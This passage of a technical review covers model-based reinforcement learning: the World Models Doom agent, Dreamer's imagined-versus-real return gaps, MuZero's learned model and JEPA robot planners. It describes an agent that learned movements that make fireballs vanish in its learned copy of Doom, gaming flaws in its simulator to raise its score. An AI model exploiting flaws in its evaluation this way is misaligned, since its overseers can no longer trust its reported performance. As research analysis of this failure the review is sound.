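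The spreads also matter for choosing between agents. A real game one standard deviation below average lasts 536 steps for the agent trained at 1.15 and 614 for the agent trained at 1.30. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the strategy learned at 1.30 as less risky. A user who mainly wanted to avoid early deaths might prefer it, although its average of 753 steps barely reaches the threshold for solving the task.

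### How the agent stopped the fireballs

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some games, kept the monsters in the learned copy from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way, but neither trick works in the real game.

The learned copy of Doom ran on the network's predictions of the next code, with no rules for monsters or fireballs, so a fireball stayed in the air only as long as the network kept predicting it. Some movements led the network into states from which it predicted no fireballs. Controllers that happened to make those movements survived longer, so evolution kept them. In the same way, ordinary optimisation finds other model errors that raise the score.

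The training data did little to prevent this. If the recorded games were like the random policy's test games, they lasted about 210 steps on average. The predictor had to simulate games up to ten times as long, played by a controller that no longer moved at random.

The controller's inputs made the trick easier to find. Of its 1,088 inputs, 64 describe the current frame and 1,024 come from the predictor's memory, which helps determine what the monsters do next in the learned game. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory instead of just the screen. Evolution could link particular memory values directly to the actions that suppressed fireballs. When the agent plays the real game, the controller still reads the predictor's memory, but that memory doesn't affect the monsters.

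Hiding the memory from the controller would have hurt its performance. In a car-racing game, where Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers on scores from the real game, a controller that saw only the frame code averaged 632 points, and adding a hidden layer raised this to 788. Without the hidden layer but with access to the predictor's memory, the controller averaged 906, enough to solve the task. The memory carries information about what is likely to happen next, which helps a controller in the real game as well as in a flawed copy.

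At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned model never fired, whatever the agent did, so it needed no trick to survive. Nearly every controller would then reach the time limit, leaving evolution almost no differences in score to select on. This probably explains why the resulting agent played no better than a random one. The model overrated all policies alike, so its forecast would have been too high whichever one was selected.

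### What the temperature changes

The temperature setting comes from a network that draws sketches, which Ha and Eck (2017) described in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*. Suppose the predictor gives bell curve $k$ a weight $w_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$. At temperature τ these become

$$w_k(\tau) = \frac{w_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j^{1/\tau}}, \qquad \sigma_k^2(\tau) = \tau\,\sigma_k^2$$

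For example, suppose one curve represents a monster firing and has a weight of 5%, while another represents it holding fire and has a weight of 95%. At a temperature of 0.50, the chance of a shot falls to about 0.3%, and at 0.10 it falls to less than one in a trillion. The chance rises to 7% at a temperature of 1.15 and to 9% at 1.30.

Ellefsen, Martin and Torresen (2019), in *How do Mixture Density RNNs Predict the Future?*, found evidence of a similar division between curves in real predictors. They trained five networks of the same kind on Take Cover and used each to simulate ten games of 1,000 steps with random actions. New fireballs tended to come from one particular curve, more often than its share of all frames would explain. If that curve usually has a low weight, the predictor will almost never sample from it at a low temperature.

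Raising the temperature above 1 makes the exploit harder to use because fireballs appear more often and the extra noise in each code keeps pushing the predictor's memory away from the states in which they vanish. Each controller's fitness is its average score over 16 games with different random draws, so a controller that relies on a precise sequence of codes scores lower than one that can dodge.

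Too much noise makes the learned game a poor place to practise, because fireballs move erratically and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. The agent learned less with the noise setting at 1.30 than at 1.15. The noise also explains why the forecast at 1.15 was lower than the agent's real score. In the conference version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the higher real score to the learned game being more difficult than the real one.

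The rule for deaths also affects the imagined score. If the predictor gives a 30% chance of death on each of three steps in a row, a player should survive all three only 34% of the time. Under the 50% cutoff, the agent always survives them. Ha and Schmidhuber chose the cutoff because it was more stable than drawing deaths at random. A different rule could have changed the agent's forecast without changing how well it plays.

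### Choosing a temperature took real games

A developer who picked the agent with the highest imagined score would have chosen the one trained at a temperature of 0.10, which scored lowest of the five in the real game. Picking the lowest imagined score would have selected the agent trained at 1.30. The imagined scores gave no reason to choose 1.15, the temperature that worked best. Ha and Schmidhuber call the temperature a setting to tune, and finding the best value took tests in the real game, even though the controller's weights came entirely from imagined games.

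Reporting the highest of five tested averages, 1,092 steps, could inflate the result. The effect is probably small, because that average is 224 steps above the runner-up, or about three standard errors. Testing the chosen agent on 100 new games would have ruled out this inflation.

The original recordings could have exposed the worst failure without any new real games. They contain fireballs, so a learned game without them is plainly wrong, and Ellefsen and colleagues showed that simple image processing can detect fireballs in imagined frames. But if the imagined player moves at random, this check will miss an exploit that only a trained controller's movements trigger. The check also can't identify the best temperature for training, because the best agent came from a game deliberately made noisier than the predictor's probabilities implied.

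Raising the temperature therefore improved the agent without making its forecasts reliable. The change from 1.00 to 1.15 turned an overestimate of 277 steps into an underestimate of 174, and nothing inside the learned game showed whether the forecast was too high or too low. The best temperature may also differ between versions of the system. Ha's guide gives 1.25 as the setting in the released code, with an expected average of over 900 steps in the real game.

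### The experiment's place in 2026

Researchers now treat the Doom agent as an early, well-known example of model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits Ha and Schmidhuber, along with Janner and colleagues, with establishing the term, though it traces the underlying concern back to control research in the 1990s. It also defines exploitation more strictly, as a disagreement about which of two policies is better:

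$$J(\pi,\hat M) > J(\pi',\hat M) \quad\text{while}\quad J(\pi,M_{\text{env}}) < J(\pi',M_{\text{env}})$$

In Doom, π could be a controller that makes imagined fireballs vanish, and π′ could be one that dodges them. The paper proves that such pairs are almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies. Some pair will be in the wrong order unless the model's ranking of all the policies matches their real ranking exactly, or the policies all score the same in the model or in reality.

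The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and the reversals it guarantees may be too small to matter. But ruling out large reversals requires a very accurate model. By the paper's formula, with γ = 0.99 and returns between 0 and 100, the one-step error must be at most about 0.11% in every state to guarantee that the model never reverses the order of two policies whose returns differ by more than 10 points in both the model and the real environment.

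*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the vanishing fireballs among 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour by AI systems. It groups them with cases in which the environment was at fault, which fits because survival time was a sensible score and the flaw was in the copy of the game. It leaves out the temperature results, so a reader wouldn't learn that an agent trained in the same kind of copy went on to solve the real task, or that it underestimated its own performance.

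Ha and Schmidhuber trained their predictor once, on random play. For harder tasks they proposed a loop in which the trained controller plays the real game, the predictor learns from the new recordings, and the controller trains again. Real data can then correct the model's overestimates, which *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) calls self-correction. In such a loop, the Doom agent would have met fireballs where its predictor had predicted none. The original problem persists, though. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) reports a world model for a ten-hero battle game that was accurate on its training data but wrong in the states the policy reached.

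## Dreamer and the gap between imagined and real returns

Danijar Hafner led the development of Dreamer, a family of agents that alternate between practising in a learned world model and acting in the real task. Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed this kind of loop for harder tasks. Dreamer's critic estimates the return from every state the agent reaches. Researchers have compared such estimates with real returns and found gaps that range from small to larger than the real return.

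### Short rollouts and a critic

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The agent trains its world model on stored sequences of its experience in the environment. It trains its actor (the policy) and critic on imagined rollouts, which the model generates.

The world model has an encoder that turns each image or sensor reading into a compact code. A recurrent network keeps a summary of earlier codes and actions and uses it to predict the next code. Other networks use the summary and the code to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. During training the model also has to reconstruct the original input, so the code must retain information about it.

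Each imagined rollout starts from a state in the stored experience and runs for 16 steps, which leaves the model's errors little time to grow. In the real task, Dreamer takes the action the actor proposes, without planning ahead.

Sixteen steps is a small part of most tasks. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, they contribute less than 5% of the return when reward arrives steadily, and the critic has to estimate the rest. The critic trains towards a target called the λ-return:

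$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\big], \qquad R_T^\lambda = v_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ is the prediction of whether the episode continues, and $v_{t+1}$ is the critic's value for the next imagined state. (Hafner and colleagues write $v_t$ for this term.) With λ = 0, the target is one predicted reward plus the critic's value for the next state. With λ = 1, the target adds up all the predicted rewards in the rollout and uses the critic only at the end.

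### How an error in the critic becomes the agent's forecast

The critic's target includes the critic's own values, so it also includes their errors. Suppose λ is 0.95, the predicted rewards are all correct, and the critic rates every state 10 points too high. The target for the first of 16 imagined states is then 9.7 points too high. If the critic fits such targets perfectly, its error shrinks by only about 3% each round and takes more than 20 rounds to halve.

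Errors in the world model don't fade in this way. If the reward predictor is 0.05 too high at every step, a critic that learns perfectly from it will converge to values about 17 points too high. If the model predicts that a robot stays upright when it would fall, $c_t$ is too high and the target includes rewards the robot will never receive. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026), which changes the dynamics model to make long rollouts more stable, notes that the targets for both the critic and the policy depend directly on the accuracy of the imagined transitions.

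DreamerV3 has some protection against these errors. Its reward predictor and critic start with output weights of zero, because random weights can produce large imagined rewards early in training. The critic also trains on stored sequences with their real rewards, though this part of its loss has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for imagined sequences, and it still uses imagined returns to estimate later rewards.

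If the critic overestimates every state by about the same amount, the agent's behaviour may suffer little. The actor learns from the difference between the λ-return and the critic's value, so in the first example an error of 10 points shrinks to −0.3 in that difference. Uneven errors are more harmful. For example, if the critic overrates only the states near a wall, the actor learns to head for the wall.

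### Agents that learn from another agent's data

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* tested what happens when DreamerV3 can't collect its own data. In each of 31 simulated tasks, an Active agent learned in the usual way for a million environment steps. A Passive agent then trained from scratch on everything the Active agent had recorded. A Tandem agent received the same batches as the Active agent in the same order and differed only in its random starting weights.

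The Passive and Tandem agents generally performed worse than the Active agent, and their critics' values were high even when the agents earned little. To measure this return gap, the researchers ran each agent in the task for four episodes after every 5,000 training steps. They took the critic's value at the first recorded state as the imagined return, subtracted the discounted reward the agent actually collected from there, and averaged the difference over the four episodes.

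The paper plots the errors for seven tasks but doesn't state their sizes in the text. It reports that the errors of the Passive and Tandem agents stayed significantly above the Active agent's throughout training. On Pick-Place, where a robot arm moves an object to a target, the error was larger than the real return even for the Active agent. If that error was an overestimate, the critic predicted more than twice the real return.

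Some of this gap may come from how it was measured. The researchers recorded at most 500 steps per episode, while the estimate of a critic with a discount factor of 0.997 also includes later rewards. If the real return stopped at 500 steps, even a perfect critic would seem to overestimate by 29% in a task that never ends and gives the same reward at every step. The researchers also note that a critic trained on its own predictions is unlikely to match sampled returns exactly, and suggest comparing average predicted rewards with real ones. But they measured all three agents the same way, so these problems don't easily explain why the agents without their own data had larger errors.

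Quadruped Run, in which a four-legged robot runs using camera images, was an exception to the link between overestimation and poor performance. The Passive agent overestimated its value there too, but its performance seemed to suffer less. It improved faster than the Active agent at first, probably because its data contained high-scoring runs from the start, although its results varied more. The paper suggests that something about the task reduced the effect of the error. One possibility is that the overestimate was fairly even across states, so it mostly cancelled out in the actor's updates, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

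### Why fresh experience corrects the estimate

The same experiments included a maze in which the agent steers a ball from one corner to the opposite corner. Only the Active agent reached the goal. In the stored data, the median visit count along its final path was 650, compared with 54.5 along the Passive agent's path and 37 along the Tandem agent's. In one unfamiliar part of the maze, the Passive agent's model reconstructed an image with the ball near the goal when the ball was far from it. A critic that is accurate about states near the goal would mistakenly give this state a high value.

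When the Active agent visits a state that its model overrates, the new data corrects the model where the agent's policy was heading. The Tandem agent gets the corrections that the Active agent needed, but because it started with different weights, its policy drifts towards other errors, in states that the Active agent may never have visited.

A better world model doesn't fully solve this. The researchers gave some Tandem agents an exact copy of the Active agent's world model at every training step. This almost eliminated the loss of performance on a hopping task, but the loss remained significant on a task with a four-legged robot. Training only on the later, mostly high-scoring half of the recordings worsened performance, because skilled play covers few of the states that a less skilled policy reaches.

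Adding 10% self-generated data largely restored the Passive agents' performance. Another agent added data only when needed, collecting 2,000 more steps whenever the world model's loss on new real episodes exceeded 1.35 times its loss on stored data. This took an average of 5.67% extra data, ranging from none in two tasks to about 20% in one.

Those percentages leave out the real episodes needed for the checks. Each check uses four episodes, so with 500-step episodes it takes 2,000 steps, as many as the extra data collection it might trigger. The method saves training data but still requires frequent real trials, which may be the expensive or dangerous part.

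### Fifty times a very small number

Fresh experience can correct a reward estimate only if it contains informative rewards. In *When the World Model Lies*, Khassanov (2026) studied DreamerV3 on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze and real experience contains almost no reward. The paper's main claim is that imagined reward reached about 50 times real reward after 500,000 steps. The preprint is by a single independent researcher and is not known to have been peer reviewed.

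The first four columns below give Khassanov's averages over five runs, and the ratios follow from them.

| Training steps | Imagined reward | Reward in stored experience | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.098 | 50 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.392 | 50 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 0.788 | 67 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 1.182 | 67 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 1.470 | 50 |

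The ratio was 50 at 100,000 steps and 50 again at the end, while the difference grew fifteenfold. The ratio is also very sensitive to its small denominator. If the stored reward at 500,000 steps had been 0.015 instead of 0.030, the ratio would have doubled to 100, but the difference would have risen only 1%. With a stored reward of zero, the ratio would be undefined.

The difference is more useful, but interpreting it requires knowing the reward scale. In the usual sparse-reward version of the task, a step at the goal gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0, so an average of 1.50 per step would be impossible. If 1.50 is a total over several steps, the stored reward must cover the same number of steps to be comparable. Stored experience also comes partly from older policies, so the difference isn't strictly the current policy's return gap. The evaluation return, below 0.05, is better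 evidence that the agent was failing while its model predicted reward.

Khassanov also reports an early warning sign, a fall in the KL divergence about 50,000 steps before the gap appeared. The divergence here measures how far the model's prediction of the next code is from the code inferred after seeing the next observation. Its reported correlation with the gap is −0.91. But the divergence also falls when a model is learning well, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated. In Khassanov's figures, including those for step 0, the number of training steps correlates with the gap at 0.99.

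In a version of the maze that gave the robot frequent (dense) rewards, the gap stayed below 0.05. This suggests that much of the problem lay in the learned reward, which Timor and colleagues treat separately from errors in the dynamics. Khassanov proposes three remedies and uses a model to predict that together they would shrink the gap by a factor of about 14, but no experiment has confirmed this yet.

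### Small gaps and underestimates

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) found much closer agreement between imagined and real returns. Their method adds model predictive control to the original Dreamer agent. At each step, it imagines five action sequences of 15 steps, adjusts each one to increase its predicted return, and then chooses the best.

Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum by driving only one of its joints. They trained the agent with three random seeds and tested each version in ten episodes. The average differences were "quite small", and they concluded that the policy may not be exploiting the model. They think the short horizon probably explains this, and that replanning at every step may also help compensate for the model's errors.

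This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from only one task and 30 test episodes, and Spieler and Behnke warn that models of other environments may be less accurate. An agent can also predict its return accurately and still be bad at the task. This one scored an average of 147 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 134 for Dreamer without the added planning. A sum of short forecasts, each starting from a new observation, is also easier to get right than a forecast of the whole episode made at the start.

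The same paper shows that the direction of the error can change during training. On Dog Run, a harder task with a simulated dog, another planning agent, TD-MPC2, overestimated its values early in training and underestimated them by the end. For this comparison, Spieler and Behnke estimated the real values by averaging the discounted return over 100 episodes.

They also tested whether a critic can recognise behaviour better than any it has seen. They took critics from a version of TD-MPC2 trained without planning and used them to evaluate a much stronger policy on Dog Run. The critics badly underestimated its returns and gave almost the same value to every episode. Critics from a version trained with planning came closer, probably because planning had led that agent to explore more good actions. An agent may therefore underrate good plans that lie outside its experience, as well as overrate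 bad ones that exploit errors in its model.

### Rollouts beyond the model's competence

In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues proposed a way for DreamerV3 to detect when its imagination is unreliable. They use "knowledge boundary" to mean the region where the model predicts well, and describe rollouts that stray far outside it as hallucinated. In their example, the difference between real and predicted reward is about 0.12 in the first imagined frame shown and about 1.3 in the last.

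Their agent trains five small networks to predict the code of the next observation. The networks tend to disagree more where they have less data, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The agent earns a bonus for exploring states where the networks disagree. It also flags an imagined state when the networks' disagreement about it is more than two standard deviations above the recent average for that depth of rollout. If at least a quarter of the states in a rollout are flagged, the agent discards the rollout before training the actor and critic.

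Comparing states at the same depth avoids rejecting every long rollout, because disagreement normally rises as the model predicts further ahead. But the filter only detects rollouts that are more uncertain than average. If most rollouts become unreliable together, the average rises too, and the filter may let them through. It will also miss an error that all five networks share.

After 100,000 training steps, the agent drove an average of 502 metres on a simulated motorway, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Its crash intensity score was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but about the same per metre driven. Exploration and filtering each improved the reward on their own, and improved it most when combined. Better task performance doesn't establish that the critic's forecasts became more accurate.

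Spieler and Behnke provide a more direct test of disagreement as a warning sign, using five critics on Dog Run. When the agent followed its policy without planning, the rank correlation between the critics' disagreement and the episode's return was −0.93, so episodes with more disagreement usually went worse. Disagreement was a weaker guide to how wrong the critics' forecasts were. Its correlation with the size of their error was 0.68 without planning and 0.46 with Dream-MPC.

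### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

A policy trained only on recordings can succeed, even though the Passive agents failed. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented Dreamer 4, which learned to play the video game Minecraft without access to the game during training. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It also used 100 times less data than an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from recordings.

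Dreamer 4 first learns a world model from videos, some labelled with actions. It then learns to imitate the recorded actions and predict rewards. Finally, it uses the same λ-return as DreamerV3 to improve its policy on imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations.

Several features of the design limit the damage from model errors. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the policy trained to imitate the recordings, which makes it less likely to drift into unfamiliar states. The policy update also uses only the sign of the difference between the λ-return and the critic's value. An imagined return 50 points above the critic's value therefore has no more influence than one 0.1 above it, although a wrong sign still pushes the policy in the wrong direction. When the model generates new frames, it adds a little noise to the earlier ones, which makes it less sensitive to its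 own small errors.

None of these features brings in new data from the game, so the critic's estimates still depend on predicted rewards in imagined play. The diamonds are good evidence that behaviour learned in imagination can work in the real game. To judge the agent's self-assessment, an evaluator would have to compare the critic's estimate at the start of many games with the discounted reward the agent went on to earn in each.

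## MuZero and robot planners whose scores rank actions without forecasting success

The scores an agent uses to plan can pick good actions while giving little idea of whether the task will succeed. For example, Dreamer can still choose well when its critic overrates every state by about the same amount. MuZero, an agent for board games and video games, rescales its value estimates while it plans, so that only their relative sizes matter. Robot planners built on a video model called V-JEPA 2 score an action by how close it should bring the scene to a picture of the finished task, without estimating reward.

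### What MuZero's model predicts

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, which planned with the exact rules of its board games. MuZero receives the legal moves in the current position but has to learn everything else from the games it plays.

MuZero's model has three parts. A representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, a large set of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function estimates the value of a hidden state and the policy prior, which is the probability that the agent would choose each action there.

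During training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game and runs the model forward for five steps with the recorded actions. It adjusts all three parts together so that the predicted rewards match the recorded ones, the policy prior matches the choices the search made, and the predicted values match a target. In board games the target is the final result. In Atari video games it is

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

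where the $u$ terms are the real rewards over the next $n$ steps and $\nu_{t+n}$ is the search's value estimate for the state after them. Dreamer's critic learns mainly from imagined rewards, so MuZero's values have a firmer basis in real play, although they still depend partly on the agent's own earlier estimates.

MuZero's hidden state doesn't have to match the real state or contain enough information to redraw the screen, so the model doesn't need to represent irrelevant details such as a scrolling background. But it can also leave out anything that hasn't yet affected the agent's rewards. If past policies never went near a trapdoor, a model without the trapdoor fits the recordings just as well as a model with it.

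Researchers call a model value-equivalent for a policy if the policy has the same value in the model as in the real environment, which means the policy's return gap is zero. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows, under a modest smoothness assumption, that minimising a variant of MuZero's loss pushes the model towards value equivalence for the policy that collected the data. The result doesn't cover other policies, including the better ones that a planning agent is looking for.

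### How the search uses the model

MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures from the current hidden state. Each simulation follows actions down the tree until it reaches one the search hasn't tried. The model then supplies a new hidden state and its value, and the search uses them to update the average value of every action along the path. At each branch, the simulation takes the action with the highest

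$$\bar Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $\bar Q$ is the rescaled average value, $P$ is the policy prior, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus for actions that the prior favours and the search has rarely tried. After 49 visits to a state, an untried action gets a bonus of about 0.9 if the prior gives it a probability of 10%, but only 0.09 if the prior gives it 1%. MuZero ran 50 simulations per move in Atari, so it might never try the second action.

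To get $\bar Q$, MuZero subtracts the lowest value in the tree and divides by the range. If the values run from 10 to 18, a value of 14 becomes 0.5. If every value were 20 points higher, 34 would become 0.5 and the search would proceed the same way. This lets one search method handle games with very different scores, but it also means good play is no evidence that the values are right in absolute terms.

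In board games, MuZero's value looks more like a forecast. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so if draws are impossible, a value of 0.6 corresponds to winning 80% of the time. But MuZero learns by playing against itself, so even a perfectly calibrated value would give only its chances against an equally strong opponent.

MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari games. In Go, it played as well as a planner that had the true rules, even when both searched for 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. Extra search helped much less in Atari, where performance levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the model was less accurate in Atari.

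### Testing the model on familiar and unfamiliar policies

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's learned model in three environments without randomness. In Cart Pole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft, and in the Atari game Breakout it knocks out bricks with a ball. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout, and saved copies of each agent at several stages of training.

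They started from states the agent had actually visited, ran a sequence of actions through the model, and summed the discounted predicted rewards. They then compared this total with the rewards the same actions earned in the real environment. To evaluate a whole policy, they averaged the predicted and real totals over the action sequences the policy would choose and took the absolute difference between the two averages.

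For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over the shortest sequences and grew with their length, up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The model had been trained on sequences of these lengths, so it wasn't fully value-equivalent even for the policy that supplied its data. The paper shows the sizes of these errors in graphs but not in the text.

The next test covered all 256 possible sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and every sequence of four actions in the other two games. In all three games, the model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

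No sensible agent would choose most of those sequences, so He and colleagues also tested policies that an improving agent might search for. They used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps. When the researchers extended the test to 50 steps, the errors grew much larger and the effect became clearer.

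These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the model was too optimistic or too pessimistic. They also leave out the value estimate at the end of the sequence, which supplies most of MuZero's forecast in a long game. The experiments show that the model is unreliable for unfamiliar policies, but they don't measure the return gap for a whole game.

### What the policy prior adds, and what it costs

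To find out how much the model contributes to planning, He and colleagues replaced the value estimates in the search with random rollouts inside the model. They ran this search with the policy prior and also in a version they call free search, which gives every action the same prior probability.

Free search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true model, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior, planning in the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning in the true model did. It never beat the prior in Breakout.

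AlphaZero used a prior to save time by searching promising moves first. In MuZero, the prior also seems to keep the search among actions that the model can evaluate accurately. In Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, trajectories searched with the prior had smaller value errors than those searched without it. This is only one environment at one stage of training, but it fits the earlier finding that errors were smaller for likely actions. It may also help explain how MuZero could search for so long in Go without being misled by model errors, although He and colleagues didn't test Go. They caution that their results may not apply to related agents with additional training objectives.

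When a model evaluates unfamiliar policies poorly, both the plan and the forecast suffer. Suppose an agent's current policy earns 50 and its model correctly predicts 50. One new policy would earn 70, but the model predicts 45. Another would earn 40, but the model predicts 60. A planner that compares the three will choose the last one, so it misses the best policy and forecasts 60 when it will get 40. The accurate forecast for the current policy doesn't help, because the planner no longer uses that policy.

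A search that stays close to the current policy avoids this mistake and forecasts more accurately, but it also misses the policy that would earn 70. To find large improvements by planning alone, the agent has to rely on the estimates for which it has the least data. It can collect that data by trying the new policy, but then it is using the model only to propose the policy and a real trial to assess it.

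### Planning towards a picture

Unlike MuZero, which predicts reward, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) planners predict features, the numerical descriptions that an encoder network produces from an image. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video encoder and a robot planner built on it. To make the planner, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a predictor on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. They used no labels for task, reward or success, so the predictor had no data from which to learn a chance of success.

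The user supplies a photograph of the finished task, and the encoder turns it into goal features $z_g$. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $P$ gives the predicted features after $T$ actions, starting from the arm position $s$ and the current features $z$. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the two sets of features. To find good actions, the planner samples many candidates, keeps those with the lowest scores, samples again around them and repeats. It replans after every action, as in model predictive control.

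In one test, a robot arm had to move 10 cm to match a photograph, but the score was lowest (best) for a move of about 5 cm in the same direction. Such an inaccurate score can still be useful, because a robot that looks again after every move can reach the target.

In trials with real arms in two laboratories, the planner planned only one action ahead. It reached a target position every time. In 20 trials per object, it grasped a cup 65% of the time and a box 25%. It picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 65%, but for these tasks the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one. The planner switched photographs after a fixed number of steps, so a switch did not mean that the gripper had secured the object.

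Later planners have kept this kind of score. The planner in *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses a predictor with 8 billion parameters and still picks the action sequence whose imagined features come closest to the goal features. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that earlier planners of this type used predictors trained with a deterministic loss, and proposes a probabilistic alternative. A deterministic predictor, like the network in the Pusher experiments, can't produce a success rate between 0 and 1.

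### How far ahead the score can rank actions

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measures how distant a goal can be before such scores stop being useful. The paper combines five frozen visual encoders with small learned predictors and tests them on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and moving objects. In the experiments, each control step consists of two robot actions.

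Their test starts at a point in an expert's successful demonstration. The predictor imagines the expert's next $K$ control steps and also 100 random sequences of the same length. It scores each sequence against the picture from $L$ steps later in the demonstration:

$$J_L(\mathbf a) = \min_{1\le k\le K}\big[\,1-\cos(\hat z_{t+k}(\mathbf a),\, z_{t+L})\,\big]$$

Here $\hat z_{t+k}(\mathbf a)$ is the imagined scene after $k$ steps, $z_{t+L}$ is the target scene, and the bracket is 0 when their features point in the same direction. The researchers then count the random sequences that score better than the expert's. The plannable range is the largest tested $L$ at which these make up no more than 10% of the random sequences, on average across tasks.

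With five imagined steps ($K=5$), the range was ten control steps for the two best encoders and five for the other three. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks, typically about 33. The range is an average over four door and drawer tasks. On six of the sixteen tasks, the score still worked at 20 steps, the largest distance tested. On recordings of a real robot, the range was zero to five recorded steps, though those steps differ in length from the simulated ones.

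Predicting further ahead extended the range. The table gives the percentage of random sequences that outscored the expert's sequence, for one predictor built on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the encoder. Chance is 50%.

| Steps imagined | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 32.9% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

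The failure was worse in one case than the averages suggest. When the task was to close a drawer and the target was 20 steps away, about 75% of random sequences scored better than the expert's with five imagined steps, and none did with 20.

Random sequences are also easy to beat. When the researchers replaced them with slightly altered copies of the expert's actions, 25% of the copies outscored the original, even though the rollout reached the target, 20 steps ahead. A planner has to make this finer comparison when its search has narrowed the options to a few similar plans. However, some of the copies may have been as good as the original, so ranking the expert lower isn't always a mistake.

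A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but didn't extend the range with five imagined steps. Training on rollouts of 20 steps instead of 5 didn't extend it either.

### Why a perfect predictor also fails

To separate prediction errors from problems with the score, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned predictor with the Meta-World simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly. They scored plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their target positions, which came from an expert demonstration. The planner simulated five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of episodes on the sixteen tasks when the targets were also five steps ahead, but in only 41% when they were 20 steps ahead. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% of episodes at 20 steps, so perfect prediction barely improved the result at that distance.

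The score suits tasks where a good plan brings the scene steadily closer to the target. But a robot may first have to move its gripper away from the target to get into position for a grasp. If the planner predicts only the first five steps, this detour scores worse than a plan that heads straight for the target and gets stuck. When the target is far away, many plans also end at nearly the same distance from it, so their scores barely differ.

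Prediction errors matter more once the rollout is long enough to reach the target. On eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead, increasing the rollout from 5 to 20 steps raised success from 17% to 37% with the learned model, and from 4% to 55% with the simulator. Both planners considered the same number of candidate plans throughout. Their different measures of distance may explain some of the gap, but a better model would probably have helped.

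This is a different cause of failure from compounding error or model exploitation. Even with a world model that made no mistakes, a robot could choose badly because its planner would be using the model to predict the wrong thing.

### Finishing whole tasks

In the next experiments, the planner controlled the arm until it finished the task or reached 100 control steps. These experiments used the V-JEPA 2.1 predictor on all sixteen tasks, with 20 episodes per task. The amount of computation is the number of candidate plans times the number of steps imagined for each, over three rounds of search.

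| Target | Steps imagined | New observations | Imagined steps per decision | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the finished task | 5 | Only at the start | 1,500 | 23% |
| Picture of the finished task | 5 | After every step | 1,500 | 30% |
| Picture of the finished task | 30 | Only at the start | 9,000 | 36% |
| Picture of the finished task | 30 | After every step | 1,530 | 47% |
| Picture of the finished task | 30 | After every step | 9,000 | 52% |
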